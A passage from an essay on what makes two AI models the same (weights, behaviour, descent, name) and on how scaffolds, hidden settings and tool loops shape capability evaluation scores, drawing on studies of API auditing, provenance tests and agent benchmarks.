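Ferrario wants a criterion under which a whole AI system can change and still be the same system, because its makers have to retrain it as the world changes. Ferrario builds on work by the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, who identify artifacts partly by their function and partly by how they achieve it. An aeroplane and a rocket both fly, but they work on different principles, so they aren't the same artifact. AI systems have no standard design to identify them by, so Ferrario uses trustworthiness instead, meaning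 the ability to keep certain commitments, such as staying above 90% accuracy.

By this criterion, two systems are the same at a given time if they have the same function, the same commitments and the same overall level of trustworthiness. In Ferrario's simplest example, only accuracy counts, and the level is

τ = 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is from 70% to just under 90%, and 0 otherwise.

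Two parcel-sorting machines can therefore be the same system, in this sense, while running different neural networks. Two copies of one product can also become different systems, as in Ferrario's example of a company that sells two hospitals a tool for finding small bone fractures. One hospital retrains its copy often on good data, the other does so rarely and carelessly, and after a while the copies perform differently.

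On Ferrario's account, an AI system can cease to exist even if its network doesn't change. If customers' habits change and accuracy slips from 91% to 89%, τ falls from 1 to 0.5. Ferrario accepts that a large enough decline ends a system, and that retraining then produces a new one, just as reassembling the gears of a dismantled watch produces a different watch. The levels can be defined so that small fluctuations rarely matter, but any such scale has thresholds where a small change in accuracy still changes τ.

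This standard is sensible for a hospital that wants to know if it can rely on a tool as it did last month. It suits capability evaluation less well, because it counts success as part of what makes a system the same. Any addition that improved R's results enough would by definition produce a different system, so evaluators could never find that R itself did much better with tools.

### Same behaviour

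People who use a model over the internet usually see only its replies, so they can't compare weights. They can ask whether two services behave alike. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. Let P(y | x) be the probability that a reference model gives reply y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same for the service. The two count as equal if

P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

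for every reply and every prompt in the task.

The tester collects several replies to each prompt from both sources and compares them token by token, counting the positions where they match. If replies from different sources match less often than replies from the same source, the sources probably differ. With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a model whose weights were stored at lower precision or whose text was watermarked. It also had a better than even chance of detecting fine-tuning after 42 training steps, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

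Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven behaved differently from the weights Meta had published. Some differed from those weights more than a different model would have.

An exact match is too strict a test of whether a company is serving the model it declares. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a service with its declared model under the same sampling settings. But *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest services run one model at different temperatures, discourage repetition to different degrees and add different default prompts. It therefore lists 16 to 19 legitimate configurations for each test and tests whether the replies could have come from any configuration of that kind. After *API-TAIL* adjusted the two older tests to tolerate these differences, neither could detect a service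 that secretly answered 10% of 200 short requests with a cheaper model.

*API-TAIL*'s own method first corrects for shifts that affect all the replies by finding the temperature that fits them best, then counts individual replies that are still very unlikely under the claimed model. On 26 apparently honest services, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. It had at least a 69% chance of detecting the 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's platform with ordinary user settings, the chance of detection was zero, even with 400 requests.

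Testers therefore have to decide which differences in behaviour to ignore. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) ignores changes in temperature and reasoning effort because they bring a dishonest seller no extra profit when customers pay by the token. But an evaluator measuring what a model can do could hardly ignore reasoning effort.

Two models that behave identically on every input can still respond differently to fine-tuning. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b. Its output equals its input when a = b = 1, and also when a = 10 and b = 0.1. But a small training step changes the product ab by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the equal weights and about 100 for the unequal ones, so the same example moves the unequal version about 50 times as far. Knowing R's behaviour on all possible inputs would be enough to tell what it could do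 in a new scaffold, but what it could do after fine-tuning also depends on its weights.

### Common descent

A criterion based on descent classifies models by where their weights came from, regardless of what the models do. Thakur and Khoury count two models as related if they inherited weights from a common ancestor, for example by fine-tuning or compression. In *distillation*, a developer trains a new network to imitate the outputs of an old one. If the new network started from random weights, it is unrelated to the old one by this criterion, even if it copies every answer.

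Their test works on networks whose layers each add a correction to a running result. For each layer they multiply the weights leading out by the weights leading in, which gives a square table M with d rows. Shuffling the units inside the layer doesn't change M. Training tends to give M a part that independently trained models share, so they remove it:

E = M − (tr(M) / d) · I

tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal of M, and I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The method then measures how closely the remainders E from two models point in the same direction. Related models score near 1 and unrelated models near 0. The method correctly sorted ten public models into three relatives of LLaMA-2 and seven others.

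Such tests are useful in practice because developers often don't say which model they started from. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite a finding that over 60% of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have no documented parent. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that a statistical pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro correlated at 0.927 with the corresponding pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated pairs typically correlate at 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's.

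Without the weights, the evidence is less direct. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same random prompts and count how often they produce the same next token. No fixed percentage proves descent, so they check whether the two models agree more often than a group of unrelated models does. On more than 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships they reported were real, and they found 80–90% of those that existed. They warn that heavy fine-tuning can hide a relationship and that similar training data can make unrelated models look related. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers tests with exact error rates, but they are resource-intensive and require the original developer's training data. *Stemma* (2026) reports that many signals in a model's replies shift with the prompt or the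 way a company deploys it. Even with the weights, according to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), long further training or removing whole parts of a network can change the weights so much that comparing them becomes unreliable.

These are failures of detection, since a fine-tuned model is still a descendant after any amount of training, whether or not anyone can prove it. Descent has a different problem as a criterion of identity, because relatives aren't usually the same individual. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) traces how Meta cut down Llama 3.1-8B to make a starting point for the much smaller Llama 3.2-3B. The two are related, but few people would call them the same model.

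A model can also have several parents, since hobbyists often merge models by averaging their weights. Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the proportions of one such mixture to within 0.011. A merged model is related to each of its parents, but the parents need not be related to each other. Identity must be transitive and this relation isn't, so being related is not enough to make two models the same.

### Same product name

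In everyday use, people mostly identify a model by its name, but the same name can refer to different things. Voudouris and colleagues note that "model" can mean the bare network, the network with its prompts and filters, or a full product with search and fact-checking tools. Developers' documents reflect this. OpenAI called its report on GPT-3 a "model card" but switched to "system card" with GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro is still called a "model card", although it covers safety filtering in the product.

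Names can be misleading about whether two models are the same. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one set of weights. In 2024, Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Conversely, a hosting company may sell a compressed version of Llama under the original's name.

Companies also have reasons to prefer one description over another. Ferrario imagines a firm that launches its chat assistant in a second country after fine-tuning it and adding a new safety commitment. The chief executive and the lawyers call the result just another version, while the engineers say they now run two systems. Sun and colleagues hold that packaging doesn't change what is inside, but they support a proposal that developers document exactly what they consider part of their model, which would at least make its name refer to something definite.

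### Five changed versions of R

The six criteria can be compared on the same cases. Take R as released, which repaired 12 of 100 bugs, and suppose that people make five versions of it:

- a compressed copy, with the weights rounded to lower precision, which repairs 11;
- R with a removable adapter trained on 1,000 solved repairs, which repairs 61;
- a light fine-tune on the same examples, which also repairs 61;
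- a long fine-tune on billions of words of new text, which repairs 75;
- R in the tool loop, which repairs 58.

Suppose the only commitment under Ferrario's criterion concerns the number of repairs, which has three levels (below 10, 10 to 49, and 50 or more). Is each version the same model as R?

| Criterion | Compressed copy | Adapter | Light fine-tune | Long fine-tune | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
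| Same weights and architecture | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Fixed in all evaluations | No | Yes, if evaluators also test R without it | No | No | Yes, if evaluators also test R without it |
| Same function and trustworthiness | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Same behaviour | No, but close | No | No | No | Yes for the network, no for the whole configuration |
| Common descent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but perhaps hard to prove | Yes |
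| Same product name | Seller decides | Seller decides | Seller decides | Seller decides | Seller decides |

This section follows Sun and colleagues in counting the adapter as part of the weights. If R is instead only the frozen network and the adapter is an attachment, then an evaluation with the adapter does measure the same model.

Only the weights criterion cleanly separates scaffolds from fine-tuning, but it has an odd result because it depends on what someone changed, regardless of the effect. Rounding the weights creates a new model, though it loses just one repair in a hundred, while adding a scaffold that gains 46 repairs doesn't. Under Ferrario's criterion, which depends only on the effect, R in the tool loop and the fine-tuned R count as the same system as each other, but neither is the same as R. Common descent groups all five versions with R, but it would also include a descendant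 that had lost the ability to write code.

### The chain problem

As a compromise, two models might count as the same if they differ on at most 5% of answers. That would let R survive compression and very light training, and it sounds more reasonable than requiring a perfect match.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. Model B gives the same answers as model A except on questions 1 to 3, and model C gives the same answers as B except on questions 4 to 6. A and B differ on 3% of the questions, as do B and C, so each pair counts as the same model. But A and C differ on 6%, so they count as different models. This is a contradiction, because if A is the same model as B, and B is the same model as C, then A must be the same model as C.

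The gap can keep growing as more versions are added. If each new version changes three more answers, every version matches the one before it, but the 33rd version after A differs from A on 99 of 100 questions. With a smaller tolerance, it just takes more versions to reach the same gap. Statistical tests have this problem too, because a tester may detect no difference between A and B or between B and C, but still detect one between A and C.

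Ferrario notices that criteria based on distance are not transitive, and requires equal levels instead. This restores transitivity, because if A and B share a level and B and C share a level, so do A and C. But levels group models in strange ways. Two models that each answer 90 questions correctly share a level even if they miss completely different questions and so disagree on 20. Models with 90 and 89 correct answers can be on different levels even if they disagree on only one question.

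Another solution is to compare every version with one fixed reference. If A is the reference, B is close enough to pass as A and C isn't. Another model, D, might differ from A only on questions 7 to 9. B and D would then both pass, although they differ from each other on six questions. This isn't a contradiction, because passing means being close enough to A, and nobody has claimed that B and D are the same as each other. The solution works only while the reference stays fixed. If a developer compares each release only with the previous one, small differences can again add up until a release no longer passes as the version that evaluators originally tested.

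Being "close enough to A" is a matter of similarity rather than identity, so someone has to choose how similar is enough. Regulators make this kind of choice when they decide how much modification makes a model legally new.

### Sameness for a purpose

Several researchers, including Voudouris and colleagues, conclude that there is no single right answer to what makes two models the same. Sun and colleagues say that a definition should be revised or abandoned when it no longer serves its regulatory purpose.

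Whether two models count as the same can depend on the purpose of the comparison. In *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models*, Cheung, Dantam and colleagues (2026) consider an online image generation service that might run a well-known base model, an adapter version of it, or something unrelated. The base model's owner may want to know if the service is breaking its licence, and for that purpose the base model and its adapter versions belong together. If the service has produced illegal images, an auditor wants to know if the provider adapted the model to make them, and so needs to distinguish the base model from its adapter versions. Cheung and colleagues built a test for each question and scored it by the chance that it would correctly rank a random pair, one from each of the two groups it was meant to separate. The licence test scored 0.855 and the adaptation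 test scored 1.000.

One objection is that identity can't depend on anyone's purposes. The philosopher E. J. Lowe, on whom Ferrario draws, held that there is only one relation of identity, although different kinds of things have different criteria for it. This is compatible with the purpose-relative view if a purpose only selects the kind of thing "R" refers to, such as a set of weights, a family of descendants or a commercial service. A light fine-tune of R is a different set of weights in the same family. Once someone has said which kind of thing they mean, whether the fine-tune is still R no longer depends on anyone's purposes.

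A more practical worry is that people will choose whichever answer suits them. Cheung and colleagues describe how a provider that is breaking a licence would like to say that its model is unrelated to the base model, while a provider caught with illegal images would like to say that it is running the base model unchanged. Similarly, an AI developer could advertise the 58 repairs as R's own achievement, then dismiss a dangerous result from the same tool loop as a fact about some other system. The purpose-relative view rules this out, because R's boundary must stay the same for both results if they inform the same decision about releasing R. Evaluators can guard against the problem by stating their criterion before the test and applying it to welcome and unwelcome results alike.

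For a decision about releasing weights, it makes sense to identify the model by its weights, since the developer hands them over and can't take them back. By that standard, R in the tool loop contains the same model, and the fine-tuned R is a different one. The official would still need to know about both, since R's weights also determine how easily other people can fine-tune it. For a customer choosing between two subscriptions, it is more useful to compare behaviour under the prompts and settings that the service will use.

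## Whose ability does a test with tools measure?

If weights define the model, the same model made R's 12 repairs and its 58 in the tool loop, but the loop may account for some of the 58. To find out how much a scaffold contributes, researchers can vary either the scaffold or the model while holding the other fixed.

### Same weights, different scaffold

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine tests, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. For most tests they used a scaffold that earlier researchers had designed for that test. They also wrote a generalist scaffold, with general-purpose tools and prompts, and ran it on three tests. The specialised scaffold outperformed the generalist one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where the model has to reproduce the results of computational research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version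 of SWE-bench Verified. The generalist scaffold was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons.

Some effects of a scaffold have little to do with skill. AssistantBench, a test of web research, requires the model to return nothing if it can't find the answer, but the scaffold required it to return an answer anyway and set a separate field to "false". Some models then put their explanation for not answering in the answer field, which the grader marked wrong. In about 40% of the failed tasks on three tests, the model met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

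Epoch AI also found that changing the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. It considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up such a test, especially for weaker models.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before collecting any data that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. GAIA consists of general-assistant tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace used 53 easier and 86 harder ones, and gave each of five models three attempts at every task with each of three scaffolds:

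- *ReAct* is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- In *Planner-Actor-Rater*, the same model plays three roles. It writes a plan, carries it out with tools, and then judges whether the answer is good enough.
- In *planner-then-executor*, the model writes a plan without any tools, and then follows the plan in a fresh prompt with tools.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the harder tasks. A software fault in the connection to Anthropic's service ended 314 attempts across the experiment, all by Claude models. The main figures include these attempts as wrong answers, and the figures in brackets exclude them.

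| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 (50.7) | 22.5 (24.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 (74.4) | 59.7 (71.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 (83.7) | 65.5 (82.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Starace's main result is that the scaffold alone raised Opus's score by 28 percentage points, from 55.8% to 83.7%. The higher score leaves out 43 of Opus's 258 attempts with Planner-Actor-Rater, which were ended by a software fault. Without the fault, Opus would have scored 69.8% if all 43 had failed and about 86% if all had succeeded, so the true gap is between 14 and 31 points. Starace treats 28 as the corrected figure. But the fault occurred after the software had cut earlier web addresses from the context, which probably happens more often in long attempts at difficult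 tasks. If so, leaving those attempts out inflates Opus's score.

The prediction about capable models held up only on the easier tasks. With the failed attempts excluded, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on those tasks shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder tasks, the gap was 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively. A strong model may succeed at an easy task even with a poor scaffold, but a poor scaffold can still hold it back on a hard task.

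Comparisons with ReAct mix the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools, because ReAct had a web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool, and it had no text editor. Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools, but the difference between them was still large for some models. Haiku scored 20 points lower with planner-then-executor than with Planner-Actor-Rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher.

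The weights in such experiments may also change. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace a model's weights without notice and keep the same name. An outsider who tests one scaffold in May and another in June may therefore be comparing different weights as well as different scaffolds.

### Memory limits and other hidden settings

A score can change even when the model and scaffold stay the same. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The benchmark's tasks run in isolated environments, with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and the most generous had no limit.

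Removing the limit raised the success rate by 6 percentage points. Between the strict limit and three times that amount, the share of tasks that ended in a technical failure fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate didn't change significantly, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the limit and no limit, technical failures fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. With more memory, the model could install large software packages and run heavy tests, so it solved tasks it couldn't solve before.

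One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing standard data-science packages and, under a tight memory limit, run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. The memory limit therefore affects which approach looks more capable, but it is rarely reported with published results.

The effect is smaller where tasks need less memory. When Anthropic gave a model five times the usual memory on 227 problems from SWE-bench, its score rose by 1.54 points. The company advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the settings are documented and match. The interface an evaluator uses to reach a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service test, between its own interface and the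 one most software uses.

### Similar scores at very different costs

Not every study finds that scaffolds affect scores much. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source coding scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For a given model, the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. However, tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

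The scaffolds also led to different kinds of failure. With Goose, most failures were reasoning errors. With OpenHands, the model tended to have trouble checking its work or to run out of turns, and with OpenCode it often idled until time ran out. Both models showed the same three patterns, so Vats and Golev attribute them to the scaffolds.

These results conflict with Starace's less than they appear to from the headline numbers. Opus's 28-point gap is the largest of the ten Starace measured, one for each model at each difficulty level. GPT-5.5's gaps were only 4 points on the easier tasks and 6 on the harder ones. A study of two models could easily miss the most sensitive models. Also, with 50 tasks, a difference of 8 points is a difference of four tasks.

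The choice of scaffolds probably matters too. Vats and Golev compared three general-purpose programming scaffolds, which probably offer much the same basic tools. Kapoor and colleagues compared specialised scaffolds with a generalist one, and Starace's ReAct scaffold differed from the alternatives in both its tools and its loop.

When an evaluation limits time or tokens, a scaffold can score lower just because it uses more of them. Suppose R repairs the same bug in two loops, using 20,000 tokens in the first and 800,000 in the second. Without a limit, both loops get the same score. If the evaluator stops every attempt at 500,000 tokens, only the first loop succeeds. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about whether scaffolds affect scores simply because one allowed more tokens.

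Making more tool calls doesn't always help. In Starace's runs, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt at the harder tasks, compared with about 9 and 6 for the other two scaffolds, but it scored lowest for four of the five models.

Costs are also easy to misread. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the importance of scaffolds with a web-browsing test on which one configuration cost $171 and another cost $1,577, while their accuracy differed by two points. But the first used GPT-5 and the second used Claude Sonnet 4, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra cost came from the scaffold.

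### When a scaffold changes the ranking

If every model gained equally from a scaffold, the choice of scaffold would affect the scores but not the order of the models. Here is a made-up example in which the order does change:

| | Without tools | With tools | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Model B | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| A's lead over B | −10 | 5 | |

The average effect of the tools is (20 + 5) / 2 = 12.5 points. The average effect of using A instead of B is (−10 + 5) / 2 = −2.5 points. This second average makes B look slightly better, but A is 5 points better when both models have tools.

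What the averages leave out is the *interaction*, the extent to which the effect of the tools depends on the model:

interaction = (60 − 40) − (55 − 50) = 15

The change in A's lead gives the same interaction, 5 − (−10) = 15 points. Without an interaction, the tools would add the same number of points to both scores, and B would stay 10 points ahead. The ranking reverses because the interaction favours A and exceeds B's original lead. If the tools had added only 12 points to A's score, the interaction would have been 7 points, and B would still have led 55 to 52.

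Such reversals are hard to establish. If each score comes from 100 tasks and the results are independent, the standard error of A's 5-point lead is about 7 points. An evaluator would need nearly 800 tasks for the lead to be twice its standard error.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Many researchers think that going from 94% to 95% is a bigger improvement than going from 50% to 51%, and they stretch the scale near its ends to reflect this. An interaction can shrink or disappear on the new scale, but a reversal remains, because 60 is more than 55 on any scale that gives higher scores to better results.

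Starace's experiment found strong statistical evidence that scaffolds don't affect all five models equally. On the harder tasks, GPT-5.5 came first with ReAct, and Gemini came first with planner-then-executor. With Planner-Actor-Rater, Opus came first if one leaves out the failed attempts, and GPT-5.5 if one counts them as wrong. The margins of error at the top overlap, so the data don't prove that the leader really changed each time. Sonnet came fourth and Haiku last with every scaffold, however one treats the failures.

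Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, looked at rankings in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which by then covered 18 models. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties, the share of pairs that keep their order is

(1 + τ) / 2

On GAIA, τ between the model rankings under the generalist scaffold and a specialised research scaffold was 0.17, so only about 58% of pairs of models kept their order, compared with 50% expected by chance. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, the ranking mostly stayed the same. On CORE-Bench Hard, the correlation between the rankings under a specialised scaffold and Anthropic's Claude Code was negative.

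Ndzomga (2026) had a more reassuring result. According to Starace, the study covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight tests, and found that the ranking of the models was stable even though new scaffolds made scores harder to predict. This may be partly because the models were far apart in ability. If models range from very weak to very strong, most pairs differ by too much for an ordinary interaction between model and scaffold to reverse their order. A buyer choosing among the three best models can't rely on this, because their scores may be close enough for a change of scaffold to reorder them.

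The scaffold that works best sometimes varies with the model's developer, though nobody has established why. On a web-browsing test, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. On Starace's harder tasks, Planner-Actor-Rater clearly beat ReAct for Haiku and Opus, the smallest and the most capable Claude models, but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5.

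Gundlach and colleagues also report that scaffolds explained more of the variation in their data than models did, after controlling for price and the difficulty of each test. That comparison depends on what was in the data. Adding a few very weak models would have raised the share of variation that models explain, even with the same scaffolds.

### When the scaffold holds the solution

In an extreme case, the scaffold leaves the model almost nothing to do. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds to help a weaker one answer theory-of-mind questions, which ask what the characters in a story believe or want. The strong model, called the builder, received 195 questions with their answers. It could write any software around the weak model, called the target, but the target's weights stayed fixed. The builder tested its scaffold on the 195 questions,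 looked at the mistakes and revised. Qian and colleagues then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions.

The target model, GPT-5.4-mini, averaged 48.8% over four tests without a scaffold. It averaged 76.3% with the scaffolds and reached 91.2% with the best one. The larger GPT-5.4 scored only 61.9% without a scaffold.

Much of the improvement came from ordinary code that answered questions without consulting the target. In the best run, code answered 86% of the questions. In another run, where the builder was Claude Opus 4.7, code answered all of them without using the target, GPT-5.4-mini, and scored 87.9%, so that score measures the program and Opus's ability to write it.

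How much of the answering a builder can hand over to code depends on the test. BigToM, one of the four, uses stories generated from templates, and the answer often depends on whether a character saw something change. A program can search for the relevant sentence, and code answered 94% of these questions on average. For MuMA-ToM, which involves the goals and beliefs of several interacting characters, the average was 36%.

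Qian and colleagues suggest that scaffolds mainly recover abilities that the target has but doesn't reliably use. Their evidence is that the gain was larger where the target had more room to improve, with a correlation of 0.75. But they calculate both quantities from the score without a scaffold:

gain = score with scaffold − score without

room = 100% − score without

A low score without a scaffold raises both. Suppose the scaffold's code answered every question and always scored 90%. The correlation would be 1, although no target had used any ability. The explanation is more plausible for other parts of the scaffolds. For example, all the scaffolds made sure the answer was in the right format, which helps only if the target had an answer to give.

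A control experiment gives better evidence about the target. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote its own scaffold, it reached 70.6% in one programming environment and 65.6% in another. Other builders, including stronger ones, averaged 75.4% and 80.2% in the same environments. So GPT-5.4-mini could produce a good part of the improvement by itself, given 195 solved examples and time to experiment. This showed that it could write a program for such questions, which isn't the same as being able to answer them when asked.

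Sometimes a scaffold contains the answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold from the official software for TAU-bench, a test that includes airline customer service, had real test questions among its worked examples. They noticed only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results.

### Dividing the credit between model and scaffold

The most direct check is to swap the model. Suppose an evaluator puts a weaker model, W, in R's tool loop. W repairs 4 of the 100 bugs without the loop. Two possible results are:

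| | Without the loop | In the loop |
|---|---|---|
| R | 12 | 58 |
| W, if R matters a great deal | 4 | 9 |
| W, if the loop does most of the work | 4 | 55 |

If W scores 55 with the loop, most of that score is due to the loop, whereas a score of 9 would mean that the loop works well only with a model like R.

Even then, one can't say what percentage of the 58 repairs is due to R. Removing the loop reduces the number of repairs by 46, and replacing R with W reduces it by 49. These reductions add up to 95, although R in the loop makes only 54 more repairs than W alone. They overlap because most of the repairs need both R and the loop.

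In their theory-of-mind study, Qian and colleagues tested scaffolds that models had built, and also ran different models in one scaffold that people had designed. Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 27 points apart, but in the human-designed one they scored 93.9% and 94.1%. Both models may have been good enough to answer the simpler questions that the scaffold passed to them, so the result doesn't prove that they contributed nothing. Replacing them with a program that outputs random tokens would show whether they did. In the run where code answered every question, which scored 87.9%, such a program would have got the same score.

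A fair comparison between models uses the same scaffold for each. When the study compared GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash as targets for AI builders, the builders wrote new scaffolds for each model. They used less code for Gemini on the tests where it already did well. The results show how well builders can help each target, but they can't separate the target's contribution from the scaffold's.

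The evaluator can also remove parts of the scaffold one at a time. Qian and colleagues did something similar when they compared scaffolds with and without a given technique. Scaffolds with special handling of negative questions, such as which option is *least* likely, scored 9 points higher. But different builders had written them, and a good builder may have used this technique and also done many other things well. The evaluator would learn more by deleting the part that handles negative questions from one finished scaffold and running it again. Removing single parts can still mislead when two of them do the same job. If a scaffold checks the format of an answer twice, deleting either check makes no difference, but deleting both could ruin the score.

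Trying the scaffold on unseen tasks tests whether it contains a solution to one particular test. In the theory-of-mind study, accuracy on the 195 practice questions was a good guide to accuracy on the full set, which shows that the scaffolds hadn't just stored the answers. But the other questions came from the same four tests, and a program that exploits a story template will work on every story from that template. Stories that people had written without a template would be a better check. If the scaffolded score collapsed on them while the target's own score held steady, the skill was in the program. For R, the evaluator could keep the loop and switch to bugs from new projects in another programming language.

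These checks are harder to apply to a discovery. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture, from 2008, implies that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than classical ones on problems without special structure, if speed is measured by how often a computer reads its input. The Czech technology site Root.cz, in *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI*, credits the proof to PSI's research system, which ran a non-public model from Anthropic. David Turturean of PSI built the system, set the problem and checked the results. The system found a complete proof on the third day and later improved it twice. UA.News, in *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, names the model as Fable 5.2, to which Turturean had early access.

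Nobody knew a proof, so PSI can't have written one into the scaffold the way the builders wrote in their rules for theory-of-mind questions. The system may still have contributed a lot. PSI's chief executive told reporters that the company builds memory systems and other tools for research, and such tools could have kept track of failed approaches over several days. The proof also builds on published work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Neither news account mentions a run with Fable 5.2 alone, or with another model in PSI's system. The proof shows that Fable 5.2 could solve the problem with PSI's system around it, but whether it could have done so in an ordinary tool loop is unknown.

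This is also getting harder to test now that the proof is public. Newer models may learn it in training, and any model with web access can look it up. A clean swap would need a model with no internet access whose training ended before November 2026.

*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes a way to report such results. Its framework, Model, Scaffold and World Reference, separates the contributions of the model, the software around it and the outside information it can use. The reporting template has fields for identity, policy, budget and trace. For PSI's proof, these might cover the exact model and tools, the rules for choosing the next step, the computing power and human time, and a log of the run. Applying the framework to public reports of AI systems solving open mathematical problems revealed gaps in the information needed to separate the model's contribution from that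 of its surroundings. A completed template would let other researchers see what to swap and what to remove, though it wouldn't itself measure either contribution.

The swap is especially useful to an official deciding whether R's developer may release the weights. Releasing R adds little to what people can do with the loop if a model that anyone can already download repairs 55 bugs in it, but adds a lot if the best public model repairs 9.

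### One common scaffold or the best one for each model

Evaluators disagree about how to compare models fairly when scaffolds matter this much. One approach is to run every model in the same scaffold. Epoch AI thinks a standard one, such as the deliberately simple mini-SWE-agent, is usually enough. If evaluators adapt the scaffold to each model, they risk tuning it to the test, and they can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or more work on its scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues found few same-scaffold comparisons when they looked at earlier results for their nine tests. Only two of the tests had results for four or more of their models in the same scaffold.

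A common scaffold may suit some models better than others. In the two-by-two example, B ranks first when neither model has tools, but A ranks first when both have the same tools. Both setups are common scaffolds, so the evaluator's choice between them determines which model ranks first.

The alternative is to test each model with its best scaffold. In the example, A's best score is 60 and B's is 55, so A wins. This seems right for measuring what each model can do under good conditions. For the same reason, Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to find out how far the most advanced AI has come.

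The "best" scaffold, however, is only the best that someone has found, and evaluators seldom search equally hard for every model. Starace notes that METR, a research group that estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete, spent two to three weeks of engineering time adjusting scaffolds for two models and did less for the others. That extra work alone could put those two models ahead. A fair version of this approach would spend the same budget on finding a scaffold for each model.

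Picking the highest score also tends to overstate the model's success rate, because it favors lucky results. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 50% in each of five scaffolds, and the evaluator tests each scaffold on a separate set of 100 tasks. The best of the five scores will be about 56% on average, even though no scaffold is better than another. The evaluator can avoid this by using one set of tasks to choose the scaffold and a new set to measure the success rate.

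Gundlach and colleagues think the choice of scaffold should depend on the purpose. Evaluators should fix the scaffold a product will use if they want to learn how models will perform in that product, but try several and take the best result if they want to learn the most the models can do. The company that runs R in its own tool loop needs results from that loop, while the official deciding on the release of R's weights needs the best result that a serious search can find.

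Starace is right that a score from a single scaffold is an estimate that depends on the scaffold. Starace also concludes that the score is not a property of the model, but this doesn't follow, since on Lewis's analysis what R would do in this loop is a fact about R. The mistake is to leave out "in this loop" when describing what R would do. Starace advises running at least one other scaffold, which is an easy way to find out how much the score depends on the loop.

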